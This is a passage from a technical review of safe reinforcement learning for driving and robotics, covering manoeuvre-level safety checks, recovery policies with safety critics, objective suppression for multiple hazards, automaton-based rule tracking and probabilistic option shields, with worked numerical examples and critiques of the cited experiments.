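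They also write that the division into desires and planning always ensures safety, but a planner that looks one second ahead cannot ensure it with the constraints they describe. A car travelling at 16 metres per second and braking at 6 m/s² needs 21 metres to stop. If a queue of stationary cars is 20 metres ahead, continuing at the same speed passes the check because the car covers only 16 metres in the next second, but by then the car can no longer stop in time. The learned policy might have slowed down earlier, but safety would then depend on the learned part again. They give these constraints as examples, so the full system may have included a longer check.

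### Highway manoeuvres with their own safety checks

*Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2025) attaches safety conditions to the manoeuvres themselves. The agent drives on a simulated three-lane highway and chooses from six options.

| Option | What it does | When it may begin | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Brakes as hard as the safety bounds allow and holds its position across the road | Always | After one time step |
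| Maintain | Keeps speed and position | If safe | After one time step |
| Slow down or speed up | Changes speed in steps of 2 m/s | If the target speed is safe | At the target speed, or when unsafe |
| Change lane left or right | Moves to the next lane centre in about 5 seconds | If safe and at 3 m/s or more | Within 5 cm of the centre, below 3 m/s, or when unsafe |

"Safe" means that the car and the vehicle in front satisfy a braking criterion:

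min(Δx, Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b) > Δx_safe

Here Δx is the gap between the two vehicles, v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leading and following vehicles, and b is the maximum braking deceleration of both vehicles. A vehicle needs v²/2b metres to stop, so the second term is the gap that would remain if both braked to a stop. The same criterion protects vehicles behind the car when it changes lanes.

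Before an option begins, the program models the car at its target position and speed, with everything else unchanged, and checks the criterion for the states between the current one and that one. It repeats the check at every time step and ends the option as soon as the check fails, so a lane change can stop halfway.

De Cooman and Suykens compare three ways of using these options. With single options, the car can change speed or lane, but not both at once. With combined options, it runs one option for speed and another for steering, and when one ends, the other continues. With hybrid options, a network sets the speed directly at every time step, and only lane changes remain options. Training updates the value estimates from every time step rather than from completed options, because speed and steering choices end at different times.

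### Results with and without options

The comparison policy had no options and set its speed and position directly. De Cooman and Suykens trained ten policies of each kind. The hybrid policies earned the highest average reward and varied least between runs. The hybrid policies and the policies without options took only about 200,000 steps to learn, while the policies with single options may not have finished learning by the end of training. Training took about 30% longer with hybrid options than without any.

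The best policies of each kind differed little in performance in further tests, and all outperformed a conservative rule-based driver. The hybrid policy and the one without options performed best in traffic denser than any in training. Options made a clearer difference to comfort. Lane changes consistently took about five seconds with options, but without them the duration varied widely and the changes were often abrupt.

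No policy crashed during training or evaluation, with or without options, so this result gives no evidence that options made the car safer. The policies without options also had hard safety bounds derived from the braking criterion. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen had earlier isolated the effect of such bounds in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* by comparing policies that had them with policies that had only penalties. The bounded policies never crashed and learned in about 200,000 steps instead of 800,000. The policies with only penalties crashed often at first and still crashed occasionally after extensive training, as the variance argument would predict.

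The absence of crashes is only limited evidence of safety. Each kind of policy trained for 3,000 episodes, in ten runs of 300. Even if every episode had used the same policy, this would rule out only crash rates above about one in 1,000 episodes, at 95% confidence. The test was also limited because the other cars followed fixed, deterministic rules.

### A dangerous switch between two safe manoeuvres

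Both designs assume that a policy is safe if it chooses only among safe manoeuvres. This is true when the car finishes each manoeuvre before starting another, but it can fail when the car switches partway.

Suppose a car drives at 30 metres per second in the right-hand lane and a broken-down van stands 120 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs 75 metres to stop. Braking immediately is safe. Changing to the empty left lane is also safe, because the car will be clear of the right lane after three seconds, with the van still 30 metres ahead.

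The car begins to change lanes. After two seconds, a motorcycle approaches fast in the left lane, and the high-level policy switches to braking in the right lane. The van is now 60 metres away, and the car hits it at about 48 km/h. Each manoeuvre was safe at the start, but the lane change used up the distance the car needed to brake.

The one-second planner would not prevent this. At the moment of the switch, the car can travel at most 30 metres in the next second, so every trajectory passes. The repeated check of De Cooman and Suykens would prevent it if the check still covered the lane the car was leaving. The criterion would then fail while the van was still just over 75 metres away, and the emergency option would stop the car in time.

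Their design otherwise runs each option to its end, which avoids needless switches. In smaller experiments where the high-level policy could interrupt options, it frequently abandoned lane changes. They suggest penalizing interruptions, which would make dangerous switches less common, though any that still occurred would be dangerous.

Running two options at once can also be unsafe even when each passes the check alone. Suppose the car travels at 28 metres per second, and the nearest vehicle in the left lane is 20 metres ahead at 25 metres per second. With b = 6 m/s² and a minimum gap of 5 metres, changing lane at the present speed passes the check, because 6.8 metres would remain after both vehicles braked to a stop. Speeding up to 30 metres per second in an empty right lane also passes. Doing both fails, because the car would need 22.9 metres more than the other vehicle to stop, and the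 gap is only 20 metres. The published starting conditions test the lane change at the present speed and the speed change in the present position, so both options could begin together. The repeated check should detect the danger as the car speeds up, but it would then break off the lane change partway. The selected policy changed speed during about half of its lane changes.

### What the hard constraints must guarantee

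To rule out the crash with the van, the constraints must ensure that the car has a safe fallback at every moment of every manoeuvre. The car must therefore leave the right lane while it can still stop behind the van, which means starting the lane change at least 165 metres away or slowing down first.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed their hard constraints into a formal model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, defines each rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The car must be able to check the condition instantly, and whenever the condition holds, the response must avoid a collision, typically until the car has stopped.

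If every step of every option keeps such a condition true, the high-level policy can switch at any time, because the proper response is still available. The designers have to prove this for the whole set of options, including options that run at the same time. They also have to allow for other drivers. The check in the hybrid design assumes that the surrounding traffic will be unchanged at the end of a manoeuvre, but during a five-second lane change the driver behind may close the gap the car would need to return to. If the car reaches an unsafe state, the emergency option steers it towards the nearest safe region, but De Cooman and Suykens do not prove that the car can always get there in time.

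Such proofs exist for part of the problem. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars following the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model do not collide along the road. The proof does not cover movement across the road, which the lane change also requires.

### When perception or the assumptions are wrong

A hard constraint can only use the distances and speeds that the car's sensors measure. If they measure the van at 85 metres when it is really 70 metres away, the braking criterion appears to leave 10 metres to spare, although the car is already 5 metres short. A larger safety margin can absorb an error of this size, but no margin helps if the car fails to detect the van at all, because every check then passes. False alarms are also dangerous because they cause needless hard braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) separate sensing errors that affect safety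 from those that affect only comfort.

The assumptions about other vehicles can fail in the same way. When two vehicles travel at the same speed, the braking criterion accepts any gap above the minimum, because it assumes that both can brake equally hard and start braking at the same time. At 30 metres per second, if the vehicle in front can brake at 8 m/s² and the car behind at only 6 m/s², the car behind needs almost 19 metres more to stop. If it also starts braking half a second late, it needs another 15 metres. More cautious assumptions would require larger gaps, but other drivers might fill them, and merging in dense traffic could become impossible.

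Rare events also remain a problem after safety is taken out of the learned driving policy, because the car still relies on learned perception. Liu and Feng point out that dangerous scenes are rare in perception data too. A detector's training data may include millions of ordinary cars but very few overturned lorries, and the planner will drive into one that the detector misses.

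## Separate recovery policies for separate hazards

An agent can learn from experience where danger begins when no formula is available. A braking formula shows when a car can still stop, but nobody has a similar one for a robot arm that must pull one block out of a pile without toppling the others. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) splits the agent into a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which steers back to safety. A learned estimate of the risk determines which policy is used at each step.

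### When the recovery policy takes over

The estimate comes from a safety critic. Its value Q_risk(s, a) is the discounted probability of a future failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Training moves this value towards

c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s is itself a failure and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. A failure ends the episode, so the factor 1 − c stops the critic from adding anything after it, and the value never exceeds 1.

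Suppose the delivery robot is near a flight of stairs and the task policy proposes "forward". Nine times in ten the robot would stay on flat ground, where its later risk is 0.1. One time in ten it would go over the edge, where the risk is 1. With γ_risk = 0.9, the critic's value is 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.17. The switching rule compares this with a threshold ε:

action = a_task if Q_risk(s, a_task) ≤ ε, and a_rec otherwise.

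The recovery policy acts in place of the task policy when Q_risk, the critic's estimate of risk, exceeds 0.15. It learns to choose actions with the lowest Q_risk. The critic learns from the actions the robot executes, so it estimates the risk of the two policies working together.

The discount factor affects how early the recovery policy starts. Suppose the robot needs eight steps to stop, γ_risk is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3. If the robot drives on past the last point where braking would prevent a crash, it will crash eight steps later. The critic's risk estimate at that point is 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, which is below the threshold, so the recovery policy doesn't start. The estimate passes 0.3 only five steps before the crash, when it is too late to brake.

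### Why the task policy gets credit for its proposal

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the program stores the step under the action the task policy proposed. Suppose the task policy proposes "forward" at the top of the stairs and the recovery policy backs the robot away. The task policy's records then show that "forward" earned no reward and left the robot a metre further back. If the program stored only what the robot did, the task policy would learn about "back" but not about "forward", and could go on proposing "forward" forever.

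For the task policy, this amounts to a world with different rules:

P_new(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if a passes the check, and P(s′ | s, a_rec) otherwise.

In an ablation in *Recovery RL*, agents without this relabelling rarely completed a block-lifting task. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a collection of safe driving algorithms, likewise stores both the proposed and the executed action.

The task policy learns that "forward" is unproductive there but not that it is dangerous, so removing the recovery policy later would leave the robot unprotected. The rules of this altered world also change whenever the critic or the recovery policy learns something, even within an episode. Standard convergence proofs assume fixed rules, and Thananjeyan et al. offer no formal guarantee.

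### What Recovery RL achieved in 2020

The critic needs examples of failure before the agent starts. For the navigation tasks, these came from steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they came from guiding the arm to the target block and adding random movements that were likely to topple something. The block-lifting task normally used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough. The agent did much worse without this preparation, while switching off later updates to the critic and recovery policy did less harm. Such data are easy to collect with blocks, but not for hazards such as hitting pedestrians, where causing the failure would injure people.

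Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks. Three were navigation tasks on a plane, one was a maze seen through camera images, and two required an arm to lift a red block without toppling any others. They gave each method the score

(1 + successes) / (1 + failures),

counted over all of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. The earlier methods often completed the task about as many times but failed much more often. On a surgical robot that had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, Recovery RL scored three times as high, with three runs per method.

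Agents with different numbers of failures can have the same ratio. An agent with 10 successes and no failures scores 11, as does one with 109 successes and 9 failures. The comparison also favoured Recovery RL over the plain penalty, because the plain penalty was the only one of the five earlier methods that did not use the recorded failures.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a failure occurred, so the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy started too late or chose bad actions. Thananjeyan and his co-authors call this encouraging because the robot could ask a human for help when the critic detects danger. With a wobbling block, though, a human could help only if there were time to respond.

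### One recovery policy with two hazards

Recovery RL has a single failure signal. In the harder block task, toppling a block and touching a moving arm count as the same failure, so the critic learns one combined risk. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, studied hazards with separate costs.

In one of their tasks, the four-legged ant has to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. With a tuned weighted sum of reward and penalties, the ant averaged 69.7 collisions and 0.39 collapses. If both hazards had the same weight, avoiding 1% of the collisions would improve the total by 0.7, while preventing half of the collapses would improve it by only 0.2, so the learning algorithm would barely respond to collapses. A weight of about 180 on collapses would balance the two terms at these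 rates, but a fixed weight can't keep them balanced as training changes the rates. If collisions alone fell to three, the collapse term would be more than 20 times as large as the collision term.

Recovery RL avoids weighing safety against the task, but using one recovery policy for several hazards requires weighing the hazards against each other. Zhou et al. found the results extremely sensitive to the weight on collapses. With a high weight, the recovery policy ignored obstacles. With a low weight, the ant tended to avoid collisions by collapsing in front of obstacles.

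Using a separate recovery policy for each hazard would remove that weight but add other problems. With three hazards, seven combinations can be above their thresholds at once, and the designer must decide which policy acts in each. Every critic's estimate also depends on what the other recovery policies do, so all the estimates shift whenever one policy improves. A policy for a rare hazard would seldom act, so it would have little experience to learn from.

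### Reducing the task reward when risk rises

Zhou and colleagues' method, Objective Suppression, starts from a simple idea. If an episode later runs into hazard i, the program trains the earlier actions to avoid that hazard, and otherwise it trains them to earn task reward. Switching completely between the two makes the gradient noisy, so the method uses estimated probabilities instead. With Q_R for the expected task reward and Qᵢ for the critic's estimate of hazard i, the training signal for an action is

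e^(−κ(Q₁ + … + Qₙ)) × Q_R − w₁Q₁² − … − wₙQₙ².

Each hazard's Qᵢ is squared because it serves as both the cost and a stand-in for the probability that the hazard occurs. The constant κ controls how quickly the task reward loses influence.

Suppose κ = 3 and the ant is in the open, with estimates of 0.1 for a collision and 0.05 for a collapse. The task reward then keeps e^(−0.45) ≈ 64% of its weight. If the ant approaches an obstacle and the collision estimate rises to 0.9, the task reward keeps only about 6%. The ratio of the collision weight to the task weight determines how much a collision counts relative to the task, and it rises about a hundredfold between the two states. This ratio works like a Lagrange multiplier for each state, but a formula sets it, so there is no extra network to train.

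This helps with rare hazards because the penalty depends on the current state. When the ant is about to collapse, the collapse term is large even if collapses are rare overall. The critic must still be trained on enough collapses to predict one. The designer must also choose the w's, and the formula doesn't keep raising the penalty until a limit is met, as an ordinary multiplier would. The method therefore approximates a limit in every state the policy can reach, but doesn't guarantee that the limit holds.

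In their experiments, Zhou and his co-authors combined this signal with Recovery RL and used it to train both the task and recovery policies. Every hazard therefore affects how the task policy is trained and can also trigger the recovery policy. They suggest that if other terms outweigh a hazard in one mechanism, it may still have an effect through the other. They trained the critic during the task instead of beforehand, so the recovery policy offers little protection early on.

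| Task | Method | Task reward | Collisions | Second hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Weighted penalties | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 collapses |
| Ant | Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 collapses |
| Ant | With suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 collapses |
| Ant | With suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 collapses |
| Driving | Weighted penalties | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 out of lane |
| Driving | Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 out of lane |
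| Driving | With suppression | 83 | 0.08 | 13.0 out of lane |

For the ant, suppression reduced collisions but not collapses. With κ = 1, collapses rose from 0.42 to 0.54, although five runs are too few to rule out chance. Collisions were more frequent with κ = 3 than with κ = 1, even though a larger κ should make the ant more careful by suppressing the task reward more. Zhou and his co-authors don't explain this, but they list the choice of κ as a limitation.

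The driving task was simulated, with three runs per method. Compared with Recovery RL, collisions fell by two thirds and lane departures by about 60%. Task reward fell by a third, though the paper describes the loss as small. The reward measures progress along the route, so some of the improvement may come from driving less. Collisions per point of reward fell by about half.

The researchers also tested a variant on recorded data from thousands of miles of real driving. It improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL alone. Nuro, the self-driving company where four of the researchers worked, then ran the method on a fleet of vehicles. The researchers write that performance mirrored the simulation but give no figures.

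### Rules that depend on earlier events

Every failure so far, such as a toppled block or a car outside its lane, has been visible in a single state. Other rules depend on what happened earlier. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must return to the surface for oxygen. One of its rules requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. With the same screen, the submarine can have enough time to surface two steps after the pickup but not 28 steps after it, so a policy that sees only the screen can't follow the rule reliably.

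RECREG tracks such rules with an automaton, a small machine with a fixed list of states that moves from one to another according to what happens at each step. With a deadline of three steps instead of 30, the automaton would work as follows:

1. It starts in the state "free". When the submarine picks up a diver, it moves to "3 left".
2. If the submarine is still under water on the next step, it moves to "2 left", and after another step under water to "1 left".
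3. If the submarine surfaces at any of these points, it returns to "free".
4. If the submarine is still under water after "1 left", it moves to "broken" and stays there.

The program adds the automaton's state to the agent's observations. Breaking the rule then puts the automaton in a state marked "broken", which a safety critic can treat like hitting a wall. The 30-step rule works the same way, with about 30 states.

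Suppose the submarine is 10 steps below the surface with 13 steps left and no enemies nearby. It can surface in time as long as it has at least as many steps left as the climb takes. Diving once more leaves 12 steps for a climb of 11, which is allowed. A second dive would leave 11 steps for a climb of 12, so the recovery policy takes over and steers the submarine up.

A full table of game states and automaton states would be too large for Seaquest, so Goodall and Belardinelli use the automaton to mark rule violations and train a neural network with a memory to predict them. The network therefore has to keep count itself. In five runs per method, RECREG earned more reward than two other safe methods and had a low violation rate. They also tested a broader rule that the submarine may surface only with a diver aboard, must never run out of oxygen and must never be hit. An agent without any safety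 method also rarely broke this rule, because playing well largely means following it.

### A different test for when to intervene

RECREG's critic estimates the risk if the agent takes the proposed action and the recovery policy then immediately takes over and stays in control. Recovery RL's critic instead assumes that both policies continue as usual after the action. If the first estimate is 1%, the second 8% and the threshold 5%, RECREG allows the action and Recovery RL blocks it. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL therefore intervenes more than necessary.

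The task policy can take a small risk at every step, so RECREG divides a total risk limit over the episode. With a limit of 1% and 1,000 steps, an equal split allows 0.001% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli find this too cautious in practice. They suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each action from the limit and carrying the rest over to the next step.

According to the theorem, the total risk then stays below the limit if the recovery policy could meet that limit from the start. The proof omits one case. Suppose the limit is 1%, divided equally over ten steps, and the first step carries a risk of 0.9% whatever the agent does. The recovery policy takes that step. The task policy can then take nine steps with a risk of just under 0.1% each, for a total of almost 1.8%. Because the total can approach twice the limit, the initial risk has to count towards the limit.

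RECREG also drops the relabelling. When the check rejects an action, the program sets that action's value for the task policy to zero. This discourages forbidden actions only if rewards are never negative, which the theorem assumes. If every step had a negative reward, zero would be the highest value, and the task policy would learn to propose forbidden actions. One of the tests below has negative returns, so the theorem covers it only if the program shifted the rewards to make them non-negative.

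The method has three versions. The first is given the environment's exact dynamics, the second estimates them from counts, and the third learns the risk directly. The table compares the first version with ProbShield, which also uses known dynamics.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | ProbShield return | ProbShield safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | −21.4 | 95.1% | −26.0 | 99.0% |
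| Bridge crossing | 95% | 1.00 | 100% | 0.93 | 97.8% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 26.3 | 99.7% | 19.0 | 98.5% |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 0.995 | 99.7% | 0.966 | 99.3% |

RECREG earned more on every task. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, within the margin of error.

The guarantees are weaker when the environment is unknown. For the count-based version, the theorem requires the agent to visit every state-action pair a number of times that grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is how far ahead the check looks and ε′ is the allowed error. With H = 30, ε′ = 0.01 and 1,000 states, that is about nine billion visits to each pair, ignoring constant factors. The convergence proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous actions the check is meant to prevent.

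### Shaping the cost of a recovery policy

An automaton seems a natural source for a shaping potential, because its state indicates how close the agent is to breaking a rule. Goodall and Belardinelli mention reward shaping as a way to speed up learning in their framework. Under the usual conditions of the invariance theorem, shaping with this potential preserves the ranking of recovery policies, but it changes the safety critic's probability estimates, which must be correct.

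In the three-step automaton, the potential could be minus the distance to "broken", scaled to run from −1 in "free" to 0 in "broken". Moving closer to a violation then adds to the cost. With discounting, as in Recovery RL, the shaped critic's value is the true risk minus the potential of the current state. In "free", a true risk of 0.02 becomes 1.02, which is above any threshold, so the recovery policy acts even when the submarine has no diver aboard. The agent would be as safe as its recovery policy could make it but would earn almost no task reward.

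Adding the potential back before the comparison would solve this, as would a second critic that learns from the unshaped cost. The version of RECREG that learns the risk directly already has separate estimates for choosing recovery actions and for checking proposals, so a designer could shape only the first. However, RECREG doesn't discount costs before a violation, so the final potential stays in the total. One recovery policy could then look safer than another only because its episodes end in "free".

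### Learning to recover on real robots

Li, Lei and colleagues, in *Failure-Aware RL*, apply the same division to robots that already have some skill and continue to learn as they work. They built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks in which a failure is anything a person would have to fix. In two tasks, a robot arm pushes a puck or shoots a ball, both of which must stay within bounds. In the other two, it pushes a fragile object past a wall or an object around a vase.

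Their safety critic is a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change over the next few steps and whether a failure will occur. The recovery policy first learns from 120 demonstrations of escapes from near-failures and then stays fixed, because failures during later training are too rare to improve it. The table shows the number of training episodes with a failure over a million steps, averaged over three runs.

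| Task | World model and recovery policy | Recovery RL's critic instead | Planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Soccer within bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object and wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push around a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Predicting several steps ahead helped most in soccer, where the ball keeps rolling after the kick. On the vase task, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The full method reduced failures by 43.6% on average compared with training without failure avoidance, but a person would still have had to intervene at least 879 times on each task.

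On a real robot arm, the method reduced failures by 73.1% over 50 training episodes on three tasks. The paper also reports an 11.3% rise in performance, which matches the average improvement of robots trained with the method over their own starting level. By the same calculation, robots trained without failure avoidance improved by 15%. They finished with lower returns on two of the three tasks, but they had also started lower. The results therefore show fewer failures with little loss of learning, but not faster learning.

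### When two recovery policies disagree

Each FailureBench task has one main hazard, so the benchmark can't show what happens when two recovery policies demand opposite actions. Suppose the delivery robot is halfway onto a pavement, with a pedestrian in front of it and traffic behind. It has one recovery policy for pedestrians and another for traffic, each with a limit of 10%. The critics estimate these risks:

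| Action | Hits the pedestrian | Vehicle hits the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 30% | 2% |
| Stop | 5% | 25% |
| Back | 1% | 60% |
| Turn along the kerb | 8% | 9% |

The pedestrian policy selects "back" and the traffic policy selects "forward". If the policy with the higher current risk always acts, the robot may roll back and forth at the edge of the road. Moving forward raises the risk to the pedestrian until the pedestrian policy takes over, and reversing raises the risk from traffic. The robot could turn along the kerb and stay within both limits, but neither policy selects this action because each minimises only its own risk.

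The robot can avoid this mistake by checking every available action against all the critics before it hands control to one recovery policy. This works when the list of actions is short. If steering and speed are continuous, the program would have to search for an action that passes every check or train a joint recovery policy. A joint policy would again need the weights that made the ant collapse in front of obstacles.

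If a wall blocks the turn, no action meets both limits. Stopping has the lowest total when the two risks are added, at 30%. If protecting pedestrians comes first, reversing is the better choice, although a vehicle would then probably hit the robot. Reversing may well be right if the robot is cheap and nobody in the vehicle is likely to be hurt, but the critics' outputs aren't enough to decide this, because they estimate only how likely each failure is.

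### Dangers without a way back

In some states, no recovery policy can help. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that is already too close to an obstacle to stop. The analysis by Li, Lei and their co-authors doesn't cover such cases, because they assume that the recovery policy finds a safe action with high probability from any state.

Once a crash is certain, the recovery policy's behaviour depends on how it was trained. RECREG assigns the same cost to every violation, whenever it occurs, so all actions now have the same cost and nothing in the training favours braking. Recovery RL discounts later failures, so its recovery policy learns to delay the crash. This often means braking, but it could also mean swerving away from a fence 10 metres ahead towards a queue of people 30 metres ahead.

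Training the recovery policy on a cost that reflects the harm done would encourage it to brake. A car at 10 km/h has only 4% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, so the cost of a crash could fall in the same proportion. But this cost should not be used to decide when to switch policies. With a threshold of 5%, a guaranteed crash at 10 km/h would have an expected cost of only 4%, so the task policy could crash at that speed on every trip without triggering the switch. The critic that triggers the switch should therefore still estimate the probability of a failure.

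Avoiding every state that might become hopeless would be too restrictive. Zhou et al. describe two vehicles that meet at a narrow passage, where entering is riskier than giving way because neither driver knows what the other will do. A rule that forbids risky places would keep the car out, whereas a limit on the risk of the whole manoeuvre lets it enter if it has learned to get through safely.

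## Checking whole options for safety before they run

Probabilistic Option Shielding, a method by Ascari and colleagues, estimates the risk of each option, or whole manoeuvre, before the agent commits to it. A critic predicts how likely the option is to finish without breaking a safety rule, and a shield then makes the agent less likely to pick risky options. The experiments compare this method with agents trained on the same options using either penalties or a Lagrange multiplier. They therefore cover all three categories into which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) divides the field: shaping the reward, constraining a second cost, and shielding.

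### Logical rules that rate each action

A classical shield uses a model to sort actions into safe and unsafe. As Könighofer and colleagues describe it, the program starts with a list of unsafe states, such as collisions. It then adds every state from which the environment could force the agent into a listed state, and repeats this until there are no more to add. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a listed state. This gives an absolute guarantee if the model is right, but the shield ignores how likely harm is, so it blocks even an action that only a one-in-a-million gust of wind would make unsafe.

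Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replaced the two categories with a probability. Designers write the safety rules in ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules with uncertain facts. In their example, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. One rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that action's safety and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

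π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s, a) × π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s)

The denominator is the average safety of the original policy. The table completes the example, assuming that turning into an obstacle always causes a crash and that the other two actions are safe.

| Action | Original policy | Safety | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 1.00 | 19% |
| Accelerate | 50% | 0.28 | 27% |
| Brake | 10% | 1.00 | 19% |
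| Turn left | 10% | 0.80 | 15% |
| Turn right | 20% | 0.50 | 19% |

Shielding raises the chance of a safe step from 52% to 68%. Yang and colleagues prove that shielding never lowers this chance. If an action drawn from the original policy is safe with probability p, the chance of a safe step is E[p] before shielding and E[p²]/E[p] afterwards. The second is at least as large because the variance of p, E[p²] − E[p]², cannot be negative.

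Even with the shield, the car still accelerates more than a quarter of the time, and training may encourage this if it earns reward. An added safety loss, −log P(safe|s) for the shielded policy, therefore pushes the policy itself towards safer actions. In three simple games, agents trained this way broke the rules about half as often as unshielded agents. In a car-racing game, a shield that rejected actions outright led to 18% more violations than no shield at all, because its sensors did not capture the car's momentum.

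These rules cover only the next step. Looking three steps ahead in a version of Pacman reduced a normalised count of violations from 0.82 to 0.57, but the program grew quickly with each added step. Evaluating it took 0.01 seconds for one step, 0.66 seconds for three and 27 seconds for four.

### From single steps to a whole option

Ascari and colleagues keep the one-step rules and learn the rest from experience. They define the safety of an option o, started in state s, as the expected product of its step probabilities:

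P(safe|s, o) = E[p₀ × p₁ × … × p_T₋₁]

Here pₜ is the safety that the rules give to step t, and T is the number of steps until the option ends. A ten-step option whose steps are each 99% safe has a safety of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. The shield then reweights options exactly as the earlier method reweights actions.

Computing the expectation directly would require a model of the environment. However, the definition can also be written one step at a time. If p is the safety of the first step, s′ the state it leads to and β(s′) the probability that the option stops there, then

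P(safe|s, o) = E[p × (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) × P(safe|s′, o))].

If the option stops, only the first step counts. If it continues, the first step's safety multiplies the safety of the remainder. The critic learns from this equation. After each observed step it computes a target y from the expression inside the brackets, using its own current estimate P̂ for the remainder, and moves towards it with step size α:

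P̂(safe|s, o) ← P̂(safe|s, o) + α(y − P̂(safe|s, o))

Suppose an option takes three steps and the last one enters a pedestrian's cell, so the step probabilities are 1, 1 and 0. All estimates start at 0.5. If the program applies the equation to every state at once, the first pass sets the estimate just before the pedestrian to 0. The second pass does the same for the state one step earlier, and the third for the starting state. Ascari and colleagues prove that N passes are enough if no option lasts longer than N steps, whatever the initial estimates. Learning from sampled steps takes longer.

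This critic counts failures in full up to the end of the option and excludes any after that, whereas the critic in Recovery RL discounts later failures. Its estimate therefore does not depend on which options the high-level policy chooses next, so the program can train the critic in advance on data from any high-level policy.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the risks of separate steps are independent once the path is known. Suppose the only risk to a delivery robot is a 10% chance that a ten-step street is closed today. The robot has a 90% chance of crossing safely, but if the rules apply the same 10% risk at every step, the product is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. Long options would look much more dangerous than they are.

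### Two maps of a simulated city

The tests use *LogiCity* (2024), a simulator in which logical rules govern cars and pedestrians on a city grid. Its original task applies a weighted penalty for each broken rule, but Ascari and colleagues give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, commits a violation or reaches a step limit. A coin toss at the start of each episode decides whether it is school time, when pedestrians occupy the shortest route.

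The large map has 43 × 43 cells, eight pedestrians and a military zone that the agent must never enter. The zone is four rows deep and lies across the direct route to the goal. If the street layout is ignored, the direct route takes 40 steps and the detour at least 78. The stochastic map has 23 × 23 cells, three pedestrians and no forbidden zone. It simulates inertia with a 30% chance at each step that the agent repeats its previous action instead of taking the one it selected.

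Four predefined options take the agent to the next intersection left, right, up or down. Two agents use the option shield, one with a critic trained in advance and one whose critic learns during training. Three others have the same options but no shield. Of these, one receives only the base reward, one also receives penalties, and one has a Lagrange multiplier. The last two agents choose single actions, one with the one-step shield and one without it. All seven learn with PPO for 500,000 steps, with ten runs each.

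### Violations during training

On the large map, only the agents with the option shield, the plain option agent and the Lagrangian agent consistently learned to reach the goal. With a critic that learned during training, the shielded agent had 87% fewer violations than the plain option agent and 83% fewer than the Lagrangian agent. With a critic trained in advance, it had almost none.

The other three agents also had few violations, but they did not learn the task. The two that chose single actions probably failed because they almost never found a goal so many steps away. The violation count also makes all three look safer because agents that don't reach the goal start fewer episodes and so have fewer chances to break a rule. An agent that always reaches the 800-step limit starts only 625 episodes in a run, while one that reaches the goal in 100 steps starts 5,000.

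All agents learned the stochastic map, so their violations are easier to compare. The table shows how far the option shield reduced them.

| Compared with | Critic learned during training | Critic trained in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 79% | 99% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 80% | 99% |
| One-step shield | 75% | 98% |

The option critic has an advantage over the one-step shield because of inertia. The rules forbid "up" only when a pedestrian is in the next cell. By then, an agent that was already moving up has a 30% chance of continuing into the pedestrian, whatever action it selects. The option critic rates the whole trip up the street before the agent sets off.

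The critic cannot fully account for inertia, though, because its input is the agent's position and whether it is school time, but not the previous action. Turning left at an intersection just below the pedestrians is riskier for an agent that arrived moving up than for one that came from the side. The critic can only learn an average of the two risks, and that average depends on the high-level policy after all.

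When the critic is trained in advance, there are almost no violations, but that count probably excludes the violations needed to train it. The critic learns from steps the agent actually took, so its training data must have included options that ended badly. Outside a simulator, collecting such examples would be as difficult as collecting Recovery RL's recorded failures.

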